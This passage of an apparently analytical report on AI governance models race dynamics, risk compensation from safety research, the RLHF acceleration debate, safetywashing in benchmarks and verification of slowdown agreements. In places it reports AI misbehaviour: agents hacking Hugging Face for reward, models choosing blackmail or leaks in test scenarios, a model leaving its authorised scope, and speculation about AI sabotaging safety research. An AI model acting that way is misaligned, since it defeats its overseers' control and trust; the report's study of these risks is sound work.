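The national project has the longest list of things that must go right. The United States has to keep its lead, keep the technology from terrorists, avoid war, overcome any technical limits, avoid building misaligned AI, turn its lead into a decisive advantage and prevent a power grab at home. If each had an independent 90% chance of success, all seven would succeed about 48% of the time, and at 80% each, about 21%. The steps aren't independent, since good security would help both to protect the lead and to keep the technology from terrorists, so these numbers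 only illustrate how quickly the chance of success falls as a plan requires more steps.

The sixth step may be the weakest. If nuclear deterrence survives AGI, as Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the project could take all the risks of a race and still be unable to stop its rival. Fearon is more worried that AGI will help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction. That risk is also the main weakness of the light-touch path, and the MIRI team doubts that heavy investment in defensive technology would fix it.

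Threatening sabotage requires much less cooperation than a halt, but it works only if security is good enough to keep out terrorists and poor enough for rival states to watch and disrupt each other's work. That balance may be possible while training requires many thousands of advanced chips, but it would be harder to maintain if developers needed far fewer.

The ratings depend on MIRI's view that superintelligence built soon would probably escape human control. Someone who thinks alignment will be easy could ignore the first column, but the halt would still have the best ratings in the other three. The ratings describe each trajectory once it is in place and leave out the chance of getting there, so they support a halt as a goal without showing that one is likely. The agenda itself lists difficulty of implementation as a drawback of a halt.

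### Players, umpires and the record so far

The exercises are less independent than they look. CFG, a European think tank, drew on internal work and structured feedback from outside experts to write the scenarios in *Advanced AI possible futures*, and also sought informal feedback from projects such as *AI 2027*. *AGI × Animals Wargame* adapted the AI Futures Project's exercise for 19 leaders of the animal movement in September 2025. Food shortages and the actions of great powers repeatedly overrode the players' campaigns, and governments that feared unrest during a war scare cracked down on mass protests. This is a useful warning for anyone who expects public pressure to force governments into an agreement during a crisis. But the game only weakly confirms *AI 2027*, because it inherited much of that scenario's design.

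The choice of players can also determine the result. In the Two Moonshots exercise, people who feared China and people who feared AI recommended different policies, so an organiser could produce more support for a deal by inviting more people who fear AI. Umpires have a similar influence when they decide how dangerous AI is or which goals it might have.

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* criticises most of the supposedly analytic war games it reviewed for failing to test statistical significance adequately, account for bias or run enough control games. Having few runs is a serious limitation by itself. If all six runs of a game ended in a race, the true rate of races could still be as low as 61%, since that rate would produce six in a row about one time in twenty. If all 43 runs of a game ended in a race, the true rate could be as low as 93%. Both percentages apply only to similar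 players under the same rules. Adding more people to each room doesn't help much, because they influence one another.

Written scenarios can be tested differently, by checking their dated predictions against events. When the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025, it found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, while most of the qualitative predictions were on track. In the scenario, the committee votes in October 2027, 30 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, the vote would come in early 2029, though a single year's pace is a poor guide to a process that is supposed to accelerate.

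The scenario was also about right on Chinese compute. TBPN Digest gives the fictional development zone 10% of the world's AI compute by 2026, which is about Epoch AI's estimate for China as a whole. But in late 2026 China had no single national champion like the one in the story, and Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba were still building competing models.

These comparisons only test the early part of *AI 2027*, which mostly extends existing trends. Events haven't yet tested whether an AI would sabotage research into its own goals, or whether a committee that suspected this would keep using it. OpenAI's agents broke rules in pursuit of reward when they hacked Hugging Face, but that is very different from secretly designing a successor loyal to them.

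## If nobody coordinates, how much can safety work lower the risk?

When an activity becomes safer, people often do more of it or take less care. Economists call this risk compensation. A driver with better brakes may drive faster, and an AI company with better safeguards may release a more capable model sooner. Competition makes this more likely, because a company that doesn't speed up may fall behind one that does. The benefit of a safety advance therefore depends on both how well it works and how developers respond to it.

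### Trading safety for speed

A small race with invented numbers shows how the whole benefit can disappear. Two equal developers each choose a speed *v* between 0 and 1. A developer's chance of winning is its own speed divided by the sum of the two speeds. If it wins, its project causes a disaster with probability *bv*, where *b* measures how dangerous speed is. A safe win is worth 1, while losing and disaster are both worth 0. Against a rival with speed *w*, a developer's expected payoff is

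*v*(1 − *bv*)/(*v* + *w*).

When each developer chooses its best speed given the other's, both settle on a speed of 1/(3*b*), capped at the top speed of 1. Safety research reduces *b*.

| Danger of speed (*b*) | Speed each chooses | Risk if speeds hadn't changed | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 33% | 33% |
| 1/2 | 0.67 | 17% | 33% |
| 1/3 | 1 | 11% | 33% |
| 1/6 | 1 | 6% | 17% |
| 1/12 | 1 | 3% | 8% |

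In this case, researchers could make speed three times less dangerous without lowering the risk at all, because the developers would use the extra safety to go faster. Once both developers are at top speed, they can't do this, and each further safety improvement lowers the risk proportionally.

Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) let users explore a fuller version of this problem in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*. They imagine a breakthrough that aligns many, but not all, AI systems with little loss of performance. Every company and government learns about it, yet a few years later the systems in use are as risky as before. In their model, a curve shows the most safety companies can achieve at each level of performance. The breakthrough raises the curve, but companies respond by increasing performance, which leaves them with less safety than they could have had.

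The curve ends at a performance boundary, beyond which further improvement is prohibitively expensive. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, by the team that built the app, concludes that small safety advances may help most when companies care little about safety, because such companies are already at the boundary and cannot go faster. Companies that are somewhat careful still have room to speed up, so only large advances are sure to make them safer.

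Modeling Cooperation notes that risk compensation usually reduces the benefit of seat belts and bicycle helmets without eliminating it. AI developers may compensate more because they have rivals to beat, outsiders bear much of the harm, and regulation is weak. Companies at the boundary could also speed up, contrary to the model's assumption, if a safety advance helped researchers build more capable systems.

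### When better safety raises the risk

A safety advance can make disaster more likely even without a rival. Suppose a single developer values the world without its AI at 1 and a disaster at 0. Working at speed *v* adds *v* to the value of the world if nothing goes wrong. The chance of avoiding disaster is exp(−*v*/*S*), where *S* is the state of safety research. The developer's best speed is *S* − 1, up to a maximum of 3.

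| State of safety research (*S*) | Speed chosen | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 39% |
| 4 | 3 | 53% |
| 8 | 3 | 31% |
| 16 | 3 | 17% |

In the first row, AI is so dangerous that the developer builds nothing. Better safety makes AI worth using, which exposes everyone to the remaining risk. Similarly, few people died in the earliest aeroplanes because few were willing to fly in them. The added risk is worth taking for the developer, but a disaster would also harm the rest of the world, which had no say in the decision.

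Mistakes about safety make this worse. If *S* is really 2 but the developer believes it is 4, the developer works at speed 3 and the risk is 78%, twice what it would be with a correct estimate. Researchers who test whether a safeguard works may therefore prevent more harm than those who invent another one.

A safety advance can also raise total risk in the model by Trager and colleagues, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. The advance would have to work at every level of performance, and the winner would have to depend on the competitors' performance through one particular formula. The single-developer example meets the first condition, because a higher *S* makes every speed safer. An advance that works only for moderately capable systems is much less likely to raise total risk, because a developer that speeds up loses the protection.

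The amount of risk compensation depends mainly on how much developers are now holding back for safety. If they are already going about as fast as money and chips allow, their response will offset almost none of the benefit of safety work. If a company has a powerful system ready and is withholding it only because it is dangerous, a new safeguard may lead the company to release it. That situation may become more common as AI becomes more capable. Developers also usually take time to respond, and the risk is lower until they do. A safeguard that has no visible effect on a company's speed in the first few months may therefore have one later.

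### How much racing takes back

Gan estimates the effect using a model of three racing companies that assumes a 75% risk. Gan makes safety research more productive in the model, meaning each month of it adds more knowledge, and calculates how the companies respond.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk at unchanged speed | Compute for capability research in a race | Risk in a race | Risk under a common rule |
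|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% | 4.9% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% | 4.3% |
| 2 times | 32% | 95% | 44% | 3.5% |

Making safety research 1.25 times as productive would lower the risk by 12 points if companies kept the same speed, but they race faster, so the risk falls by only about nine. Across the three higher levels of productivity, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction. Companies speed up because less danger remains, so another month of delay would remove less of it and be less worth the ground they would lose.

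Racing companies offset some of the benefit of safety work by going faster, but about two thirds to three quarters of it survives. Doubling the productivity of safety research cuts the risk to 44% without any agreement, while a common rule with at most 12 months' delay and ordinary safety research leaves it at 47%. At double productivity, the companies also reach the model's limit of 95% of compute for capability research, so they can't offset further gains by going faster.

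If safety research is only three quarters as productive, the companies go straight to the 95% limit and the risk rises to 89%, because researchers would learn too little from a delay to justify falling behind.

Gan also models a requirement that every company devote more compute to safety. Raising the safety share from 5% to 10% of compute lowers the risk in a race to 67.5%, and raising it to 25% lowers it to 53.6%. The gains are small partly because Gan assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute and the rest grows with the square root of the safety share, so five times the compute makes knowledge grow only about 1.6 times as fast. If development speed stayed the same, that would lower the risk to about 46%. The risk is higher than that because companies in a race speed up by putting the remaining 75% of their compute into capability research.

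Under a common rule on speed, the same 25% safety share gives a risk of 4.1%. Most of the difference between 53.6% and 4.1% comes from years of delay that no government has come close to accepting. A common rule limited to a year's delay cuts the risk by 28 points. A 25% safety share cuts it by 21 points without any limit on speed, so safety work still matters without such a rule, although someone would have to make all three companies pay for it.

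Because Gan's inputs are so uncertain, the claim that racing offsets some but not all of a safety gain is more plausible than any specific estimate of how much it offsets.

### Faster safety progress can slow a race

Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress makes restraint easier. When the safety threshold in their model rises faster (a higher *g*, measured as a fraction of the companies' top speed), companies that keep pace with it can also grow faster, so they give up less by not racing.

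With the profit figures from the earlier example (*α* = 0.30 and *β* = 0.20), raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 changes the possible outcomes as follows:

| Hazard per year above the threshold | Equilibria when *g* is 0.5 | Equilibria when *g* is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | Racing only | Racing or pacing |
| 10% | Racing or pacing | Pacing, but not perpetual racing |

Companies already past the threshold also become more willing to stop as *g* rises. Suppose the hazard is 10% a year and two equal companies are past the threshold. By the paper's formulas, when *g* is 0.5 they will pause and wait for safety to catch up only if they are less than about 1.6 years of full-speed development past it. When *g* is 0.8, the limit rises to about 4.3 years. Safety research could therefore turn a race that neither company wants to stop into one that both would stop if they trusted each other.

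Fast safety progress can't always rule out perpetual racing. It does in the table, where crossing the threshold by any amount brings the full hazard. But if the hazard starts at zero and grows steadily with distance above the threshold, which it might, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the companies can. The companies would then stay so close to the threshold that slowing down would hardly make them safer. With the same profit figures, this happens when each year of full-speed development past the threshold adds less than about 1.5 percentage points to the yearly hazard.

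The two models differ on whether safety progress speeds companies up because they rest on different assumptions about what safety research achieves. In Gan's model, safety knowledge reduces the danger by the same proportion at every level of capability. More knowledge makes fast development less dangerous, but the danger never reaches zero, so companies have no safe speed to aim for. Fudenberg and Koh assume that there is a safe speed and that everyone knows what it is.

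Their companies can also respond to each other and have no final prize to win, whereas Gan's companies choose a research share once and compete for a prize that rewards finishing early.

Real safety research probably does some of each. A technique that makes every model somewhat less likely to misbehave resembles Gan's knowledge, and developers may give up part of the benefit by moving faster. A reliable way to show that a model is safe below a certain level of capability resembles the threshold, especially if outsiders can check it. This is one reason to value tests and safety standards that rivals accept, even if the tests alone don't make any model safer.

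### Methods that rivals will adopt

Without an agreement, a safety method spreads only if developers choose to use it, so it matters how much the method reduces performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes, for example, that AI agents might be slower if they have to explain their reasoning in a form people can read. It recommends improving the performance of safe designs so that developers lose less by choosing them. It also recommends measuring the gain in safety and the loss of performance on realistic tasks, so that developers can make a sensible decision about whether to use a precaution.

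Making safeguards less burdensome doesn't have to speed up development. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer that will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety and chooses the measures that provide the most safety for the usefulness lost. If a company behaves like this, a safeguard that sacrifices less usefulness leaves room for another one. But Redwood Research warns that developers don't always choose measures this way, and a company under pressure might instead decide to give up less usefulness for safety.

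Safety methods that sacrifice little performance are particularly valuable when rivals are close in capability. In the model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), developers that give up little performance for safety remain careful even when they are almost equally capable. When safety requires giving up a lot of performance, subsidies that bring competitors closer together make them less careful. So a government that helps smaller AI companies catch up could make the race more dangerous if it does so before developers can be safe without losing much performance.

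It may also matter who receives a method. Earlier, with five developers that each carried a fixed risk, giving everyone a safety method was clearly best. Risk compensation makes the choice less obvious, because everyone can also use the method to go faster. Modeling Cooperation lists several kinds of help that can still lower the risk:

- improvements that don't carry over to higher levels of performance
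- improvements that only the leader receives
- help for the laggard when the leader is already at the performance boundary.

*Information in risky technology races* also suggests sharing safety knowledge with the leader when a developer that loses the race could still cause a disaster, even though the loser is then part of the danger. The reasoning is that policymakers should pay more attention to highly capable developers and encourage them not to neglect their share of the precautions. The article also cautions against relying heavily on any one model, including its own. Withholding a safety method from most developers because of a model's result is a big gamble, and publication still seems better for a safeguard that is cheap and hard to use to speed up development.

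Safety work by outsiders may also replace work companies would have done themselves. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* argues that companies pay for safety until another dollar spent on it brings them no more commercial benefit than a dollar spent on capabilities. If a company would otherwise do 100 units of safety work and outsiders publish 20 of them, it may do only 80 and spend the savings on going faster. Gan's model can't show this effect because it fixes the safety share in advance.

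The post argues that companies have had stronger commercial reasons to pay for safety since the Hugging Face incident, so outsiders who do similar work are more likely to duplicate what companies do themselves. Research that companies have little reason to fund, such as ambitious approaches to aligning much more capable AI, is less likely to displace company work. The post describes its model as simplified and concedes that people who care about preventing catastrophe may do the same job better than a company that only wants to avoid lawsuits.

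The post also argues that safety work that stops small accidents today could delay the regulation or treaty needed to stop a large one later. Visible accidents make governments and companies worry and put more effort into safety. That effort prevents accidents, and the worry fades. The post suggests that companies might not yet want to use methods that restrict and monitor possibly misaligned AI, as long as AI systems couldn't take over the world even without those restrictions.

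This is risky advice. Nobody can reliably predict when AI will become that dangerous, as the post partly acknowledges, and a company that waits for the right moment might miss it. An accident might also lead to a bad law or none. Researchers can create concern more safely by demonstrating failures in controlled tests and explaining them to officials.

### Spending a lead on safety

In Gan's model, a company that slows down alone lowers the risk much less than a common rule would. But that company starts level with its rivals and falls behind straight away, whereas a company with a lead can wait for some months and still finish first. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader is more willing to wait when its capability isn't too far above the safety threshold. It then pauses until its rival catches up, and the two continue together. A leader far above the threshold keeps racing, so it helps to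 pause early.

The table combines Greenblatt's rough estimates of the time available at each level of political will with Gan's formulas to show how much that time might lower the risk. It assumes that only one project matters, either because rivals can't finish first or because they are waiting too.

| Level of political will | Extra time for safety work | Risk in Gan's model |
|---|---|---|
| No extra time | None | 75% |
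| Plan C: a leading company spends its own lead | 2 to 9 months | 71% to 54% |
| Plan B: the US government secures a lead | 1 to 3 years | 47% to 12% |
| Plan A: strong international cooperation | About 10 years | About 6% after the first four years |

In Plan D, a small team with almost no support from management gets little or no extra time, so whatever it achieves has to come from better methods, which the table leaves out. According to Gan, Greenblatt estimates the risk at 75% for a takeoff period with almost no safety effort. This is one researcher's judgement, and it happens to match the figure Gan took from the AI Futures Project.

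In the model's combined numbers, a two-month lead hardly lowers the risk, while a nine-month lead removes more than a quarter of it. These numbers probably understate what a determined leader could do, because safety research stays at 5% of compute, and a company that had slowed down for safety would presumably devote more compute to it. But the table leaves out the danger from everyone else. A company's lead is also shorter than its country's. Anthropic may be months ahead of Moonshot AI, but OpenAI and Google are closer behind, so an American company can't use the whole American lead unless the other American companies also slow down.

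### Having AI do the safety research

Using AI to speed up safety research could change these estimates more than any other practical approach. In Gan's baseline, AI raises the productivity of capability research but not of safety research. If AI speeds up both, the model understates what safety work could achieve in a race.

Timing limits the benefit, though. In Gan's model, the last three of the 18 months at full speed contain half of the progress and three quarters of the danger. If AI made safety research ten times as productive for those three months, researchers would do two and a half years of ordinary work, but much of it would arrive after the danger it was meant to reduce. A company that slowed down near the end would benefit far more from the same AI help.

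Some forecasters also expect AI to automate most capabilities research before most safety research, mainly because capabilities results are easier to check. An AI trying to make training cheaper can measure whether each change worked, so it can try thousands of variations and keep the best. It is much harder to tell whether an idea about aligning a future system is right. Capabilities research also relies more on routine engineering and offers companies more profit, and a misaligned AI would have less reason to sabotage it than safety research.

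Even a short delay in speeding up safety research could be harmful. If AI made capabilities research ten times as fast two years before it did the same for safety research, developers would make 20 years' worth of capabilities progress at today's pace in those two years.

The order isn't certain, and it will differ between fields. Better methods for the initial training of large models may come slowly because testing them takes huge amounts of compute, which more AI workers wouldn't provide. Theoretical work on alignment needs little compute, so extra workers could help a lot if anyone could check their results. Tests for dangerous capabilities and methods for supervising untrusted AI involve a lot of engineering and are probably easier to automate.

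As AI improves, capabilities researchers may also have to wait longer for results. Testing a model on week-long tasks may take a week per result, while some alignment experiments would still take hours. The expectation that safety work will be automated second rests on judgements about which work is easiest to automate, and nobody has yet observed the actual order.

Safety researchers can influence the order. They can turn vague problems into tests with clear scores, for example by deliberately building models with known flaws and checking which methods find them. They can write detailed research proposals now for AI systems to carry out later, and publish records of failed experiments that those systems can learn from. Companies could also let safety researchers use each new model for a month before anyone uses it to improve capabilities. But a company that did this would give up a month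 of faster capability research while its rivals carried on, so the companies under the most pressure to race would be the least likely to agree.

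## Does safety research speed up AI development?

Besides prompting risk compensation, safety research can change how fast developers are able to go and what they are willing to release. It may speed development up in three ways:

- A technique invented for safety also makes models more capable.
- Models that do what people ask are more useful, so they earn more money and attract more investment.
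- Researchers solve a safety problem that was holding back a release.

It may also slow development down:

- Testing takes time, and a model that fails its tests has to wait.
- Safety work takes people and compute that would otherwise go to capability research.
- Researchers find something so worrying that a company or government pauses.

The same safety project can both slow AI development and speed it up. A test for deception might delay this year's model and then help engineers fix next year's sooner. The effect also depends on what would have happened without the research. Fixing a flaw brings a model's release forward only if the company would have waited for the fix. If the company would have released the flawed model anyway, the fix makes the release safer but no earlier.

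An earlier release isn't always bad. It depends largely on which problems the safety fix behind it leaves unsolved. Suppose an AI agent that manages company accounts sometimes pays the wrong supplier, and nobody will buy it until researchers correct this. If the correction also makes the agent less likely to do something catastrophic, it may be worthwhile even though the agent goes on sale sooner. But if catastrophic behaviour has a different cause and only appears in much more capable systems, the correction mainly brings in money to build those systems.

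### Learning from human feedback

The most disputed example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose the better of two answers from a model, and a second model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly.

RLHF for modern AI systems came largely out of safety research. Paul Christiano, who worked on it at OpenAI from 2017, defends that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He wanted to train AI on people's judgements of its actions, so that nobody would have to write down a formula for human values. He saw this as a basic step towards having AI help people judge actions too complicated to assess alone. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical. An early prototype with language models looked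 too weak to be worth scaling up. OpenAI finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019.

The commercial value of training on human feedback became obvious in 2022, when OpenAI tested its InstructGPT models. Human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model didn't know more, but it had learned to do what the user asked, whereas GPT-3 was trained only to continue a text. Customers pay for usefulness, and training on human judgements improved usefulness more than a hundredfold difference in size did. InstructGPT also learned from example answers written by people, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the feedback.

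ChatGPT followed at the end of 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, argued in the comments on Christiano's post that ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF.

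Christiano thought RLHF had mattered much less. He argued that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and that other developers would have adopted RLHF once it became profitable. He gave other reasons for ChatGPT's success, including that it was built for conversation, that anyone could use it easily, and that the public hadn't noticed how far language models had come since GPT-3.

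The two then tried to convert their disagreement into time. Habryka put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, so an extra $10 billion would be 2% to 5%. Their estimates differ by less than the tone of the argument suggests:

| What sped up AI | Who estimated it | How much sooner AGI or powerful AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI | Christiano | A few days |
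| The release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1 to 4 weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT | Habryka | 8 to 16 weeks |

If RLHF accounts for half of Habryka's figure, it brought AGI forward by four to eight weeks. His estimate was higher partly because he thought the new money would go more directly into AGI than most AI investment does, and partly because he gave some weight to the possibility of a much more intense race. These are all guesses, and Christiano was judging his own work.

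Two comparisons failed to settle how much RLHF contributed. The first was between two OpenAI models, one trained on answers that people rated highly and a later one trained with reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen tests suggesting that the later model was a real but modest improvement, but others pointed out that it might also have had better data. Habryka's evidence was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved so badly in early 2023 that he considered it unviable as a product. People in the discussion believed that Microsoft had built it without RLHF, but they were guessing, and careless training or access to web searches could also explain its behaviour.

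Another critic argued that if other developers would soon have used RLHF anyway, the safety researchers achieved nothing, and if not, they sped up a dangerous technology. Christiano replied that most research has its effect by making something happen sooner. Earlier RLHF let safety researchers start earlier on the problems it doesn't solve, and this benefit has to be weighed against the acceleration. This is a good answer, but it also means that an advocate of RLHF can't count its whole benefit while counting only a few weeks of the harm.

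He also argued that avoiding RLHF would have slowed AI development only temporarily, because people would have underestimated language models for longer and then rushed to invest once they saw what the models could do. He would rather that training a transformative model cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because the higher figure leaves less room for a sudden increase in spending. He expects most useful safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous. This argument is stronger if governments and researchers use the early warning well than if the warning mainly attracts competitors.

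In the same exchange, Christiano said the best argument for harm was instead that people motivated by safety had helped to train large language models. Safety research can therefore draw talent into capability work as well as away from it, and counting safety papers would not show this.

The RLHF case shows that a safety project can produce a commercially important technique. But people argue about RLHF because it was so successful, so the case doesn't show how often this happens.

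### Research with two uses

Interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour, could also speed up AI development. A tool that helps engineers find out why a model lies to its users might also help them find out why it makes mistakes in long calculations, and they could then fix both problems. The tool could also slow development if a company used it to discover that a model had a hidden goal and decided to stop training.

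Some researchers go further and want to improve particular AI abilities on purpose. Alignment research often involves questions whose answers are hard to check, and current models are poor at these. Improving the models' ability to handle such questions could let AI do more of the research. Critics reply that the same weakness holds back capability research. They point out that asking a model to "think step by step" looked like a harmless way to get better answers, but it helped inspire a new generation of models trained to reason at length.

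The critics also doubt that AI's ability to do alignment research is the main obstacle. An AI that is good at this research is useful only if people can trust its results, and companies have more reason to improve its ability than its trustworthiness. Supporters of the plan sometimes say that these abilities are neglected and easy to improve, but also that their work won't speed up the leading companies because the easy improvements are gone. If the abilities overlap with those needed for capability research, it is hard to see how both claims could be true.

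### When a safety score measures capability

Research can also speed up development if the people doing it measure safety badly. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything apart from general ability. They combined each model's scores on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of about 68% with one another.

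In this selection of their results, a higher safety score always means a safer model:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33% |
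| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists attempts to get around its restrictions | −31% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the answer a user favours | −67% |
| WMDP biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied correlated closely with capability. They call it safetywashing when a developer uses such scores to present a more capable model as a safer one. MT-Bench, whose scores had a 79% correlation with capability, measures how well a model satisfies human preferences, which is also what RLHF trains it to do.

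These correlations show that more capable models tend to do better on certain tests, possibly without any safety research. They don't show that safety research makes models more capable. The implication for speed is narrower. A team trying to raise a TruthfulQA score may succeed by improving the model in general, which would be capability research even if the team called it safety research. Larger models did worse on tests of sycophancy and dangerous knowledge, so work on those problems is harder to mistake for ordinary progress.

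The result can depend heavily on the choice of metric. Ren and colleagues studied calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Across language models, one common measure of calibration had a 96% correlation with accuracy, while another had only a 20% correlation.

Later studies support the general warning, though none repeats the original test exactly. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks meant to measure the same aspect of safety often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, agreed more with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. Ren and colleagues had found the same problem in one part of BBQ. The problem matters because, according to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies report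 for a new model.

For AI agents, the evidence is more mixed. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) examined four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, shows a model records of an agent's actions and asks whether they are unsafe. A score that counts both missed dangers and false alarms correlated at 0.71 with general knowledge, while the share of harmless records that a model correctly cleared correlated at only 0.16. The second correlation was 0.85 when the team had tested only nine models, which is a good reason to distrust small samples. A more serious problem is that a program that always answers "unsafe" would get a better headline score on R-Judge than five of the 21 models that gave valid answers.

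More capable agents may also be less safe in some respects. Wang and colleagues found that models with more knowledge were somewhat more likely to choose blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites several other benchmarks on which more capable models were reportedly more vulnerable to attack or misbehaved more, but it didn't verify those results. If the pattern holds, capability research alone won't solve these problems, and companies will need safety research before they can sell highly capable agents with confidence.

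### Tests that hold back a release

In a prominent recent case, internal testing held back a model's release. OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, in September 2026 because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. Without those tests, OpenAI would presumably have released the model.

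A method that reliably keeps agents within their authorised scope could now bring that release forward. A safeguard may already have had this effect with the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI rated the model's cyber capabilities critical, the highest risk level in its framework, but still began a wide release in September with a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. If OpenAI would otherwise have held the model back, the safeguard made the release possible.

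Delaying a model's release may not slow work on the next model much, because the company can still use the unreleased model to help its own researchers. The company does lose sales and customer feedback. A pause in training, which OpenAI also announced in 2026, affects capability more directly.

The slowdown from giving safety research a larger share of compute depends on where the compute comes from. In Gan's model, moving one percentage point of compute out of capability research delays the end of the takeoff period by about three days. Doubling the assumed 5% safety share with compute from capability research would therefore delay it by a little over half a month. If a company instead took the compute it uses to serve customers, capability research wouldn't slow down.

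### The sign and the size of the effect

Andrew Critch, who wrote the story about automated companies, claims that advances in safety and alignment almost always bring AGI closer. He argues that companies almost immediately use any improvement in making AI do what they want, to sell products and to build better tools for their own programmers. He doesn't conclude that safety research is bad, and thinks AGI could even be safer if it arrives sooner, since a long delay might leave a large stock of spare compute for the first AGI to exploit.

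The usual reply is that safety researchers are too few to speed up AI development much. Christiano expects their accidental contribution to capability to be a small part of total progress, because there are few of them and they aren't trying to speed things up. Hobbhahn and Räuker roughly counted research papers from 2021 and found 533 on AI safety, compared with 35,000 to 47,000 on AI in general, or about one in 100. The count is old, relies on keywords and doesn't measure money or staff.

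Critch describes the direction of the effect and Christiano its size, so both could be right. Suppose safety papers contributed as much to capability, on average, as other AI papers, which probably overstates their contribution. They make up 1.5% of the total, so without them ten years of progress would take about two months longer. But averages can mislead when one technique matters more than thousands of papers. Hobbhahn and Räuker add that safety researchers are unusually interested in AGI, so their discoveries may be more relevant to it than those in a typical paper.

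Critch's "almost always" is convincing for methods that make AI follow instructions, since a company can sell the improvement. It is much less convincing for a test that shows a model is dangerous, or for evidence that a popular training method produces deceptive systems. Such findings give companies a reason to wait, although they may later help them build a better product.

Secrecy is one way to limit the side effects. MIRI, for example, decided to keep its results private by default because publishing them might speed up AI. But Hobbhahn and Räuker warn that results can leak, and that merely showing something is possible can encourage others to try it. They cite EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, which claimed that over 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done as soon as its paper was published. The percentage can't be taken literally, but the claim suggests that withholding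 the details of a striking result may achieve little. Secrecy also keeps safety methods from the careless developers who most need them. It therefore makes most sense for discoveries that would advance capabilities a lot and safety only slightly.

### How much safety would pay for a lost month?

A safety result that speeds up development can still lower the overall risk if it makes AI sufficiently safer. Gan's model of three racing companies gives a rough idea of how much is enough. At racing speed, the cumulative hazard over the takeoff period is 1.39, which corresponds to a 75% risk of disaster, and the value of a month of delay is 0.083. A result that brings the end of takeoff forward by one month must therefore cut the hazard by about

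0.083/1.39 ≈ 6%

to pay for itself. Without any safety benefit, losing the month would raise the risk from 75% to about 77%. This is approximate arithmetic on an illustrative model, so it shows how to make the comparison and doesn't measure any real technique.

The same calculation gives these break-even points for some of the delays that Christiano and Habryka discussed:

| Time by which AI arrives sooner | Cut in hazard needed to break even |
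|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.6% |
| 1 week | 1.4% |
| 4 weeks | 5.5% |
| 8 weeks | 11% |
| 16 weeks | 22% |

The table weights every lost month equally. That is reasonable over this range, since the fastest race in Gan's model finishes 3.4 months early and each of those months adds about 0.08 to the hazard. A large safety advance could easily pass the test. Making safety research 1.25 times as productive cuts the hazard by about 28% at unchanged speed, enough to offset more than 16 lost weeks. A method that only makes a chatbot more polite would probably fail even if it sped up development by only a week.

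RLHF doesn't fit the table neatly because it sped up AI development years before any takeoff period. If safety knowledge grew as fast in those years as it does in Gan's model, losing a month of that growth would raise the later hazard by about 9%, and a safety result would have to cut that hazard by about 8% to break even. This threshold is higher than those in the table because an earlier start takes away research time without shortening anyone's exposure to dangerous systems. But if most useful safety research has to wait for more capable models, as Christiano expects, losing an early month matters less and the threshold could be well below 8%.

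By the same calculation, a finding that persuades all three companies to wait one month helps about as much as a technique that cuts the hazard by 6%, even if the finding solves no technical problem. If it persuades only one company and the other two don't change their speed, it helps about as much as a 2% cut.

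## Could an agreement to slow down be checked and kept?

A government that has agreed to slow down won't do so for long if it suspects its rival is carrying on. An agreement therefore needs verification that can reveal a breakout, meaning a secret or open return to development, early enough for other states to respond.

### Chips, data centres, training runs and research

To build a more capable model in secret, a state needs chips, somewhere to run them, a long training run and people with the right skills. Inspectors can look for each of these.

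| What inspectors check | How they check it | How a state could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales and factory records, declarations, counts, cameras | Leave chips out of its declaration or smuggle in new ones |
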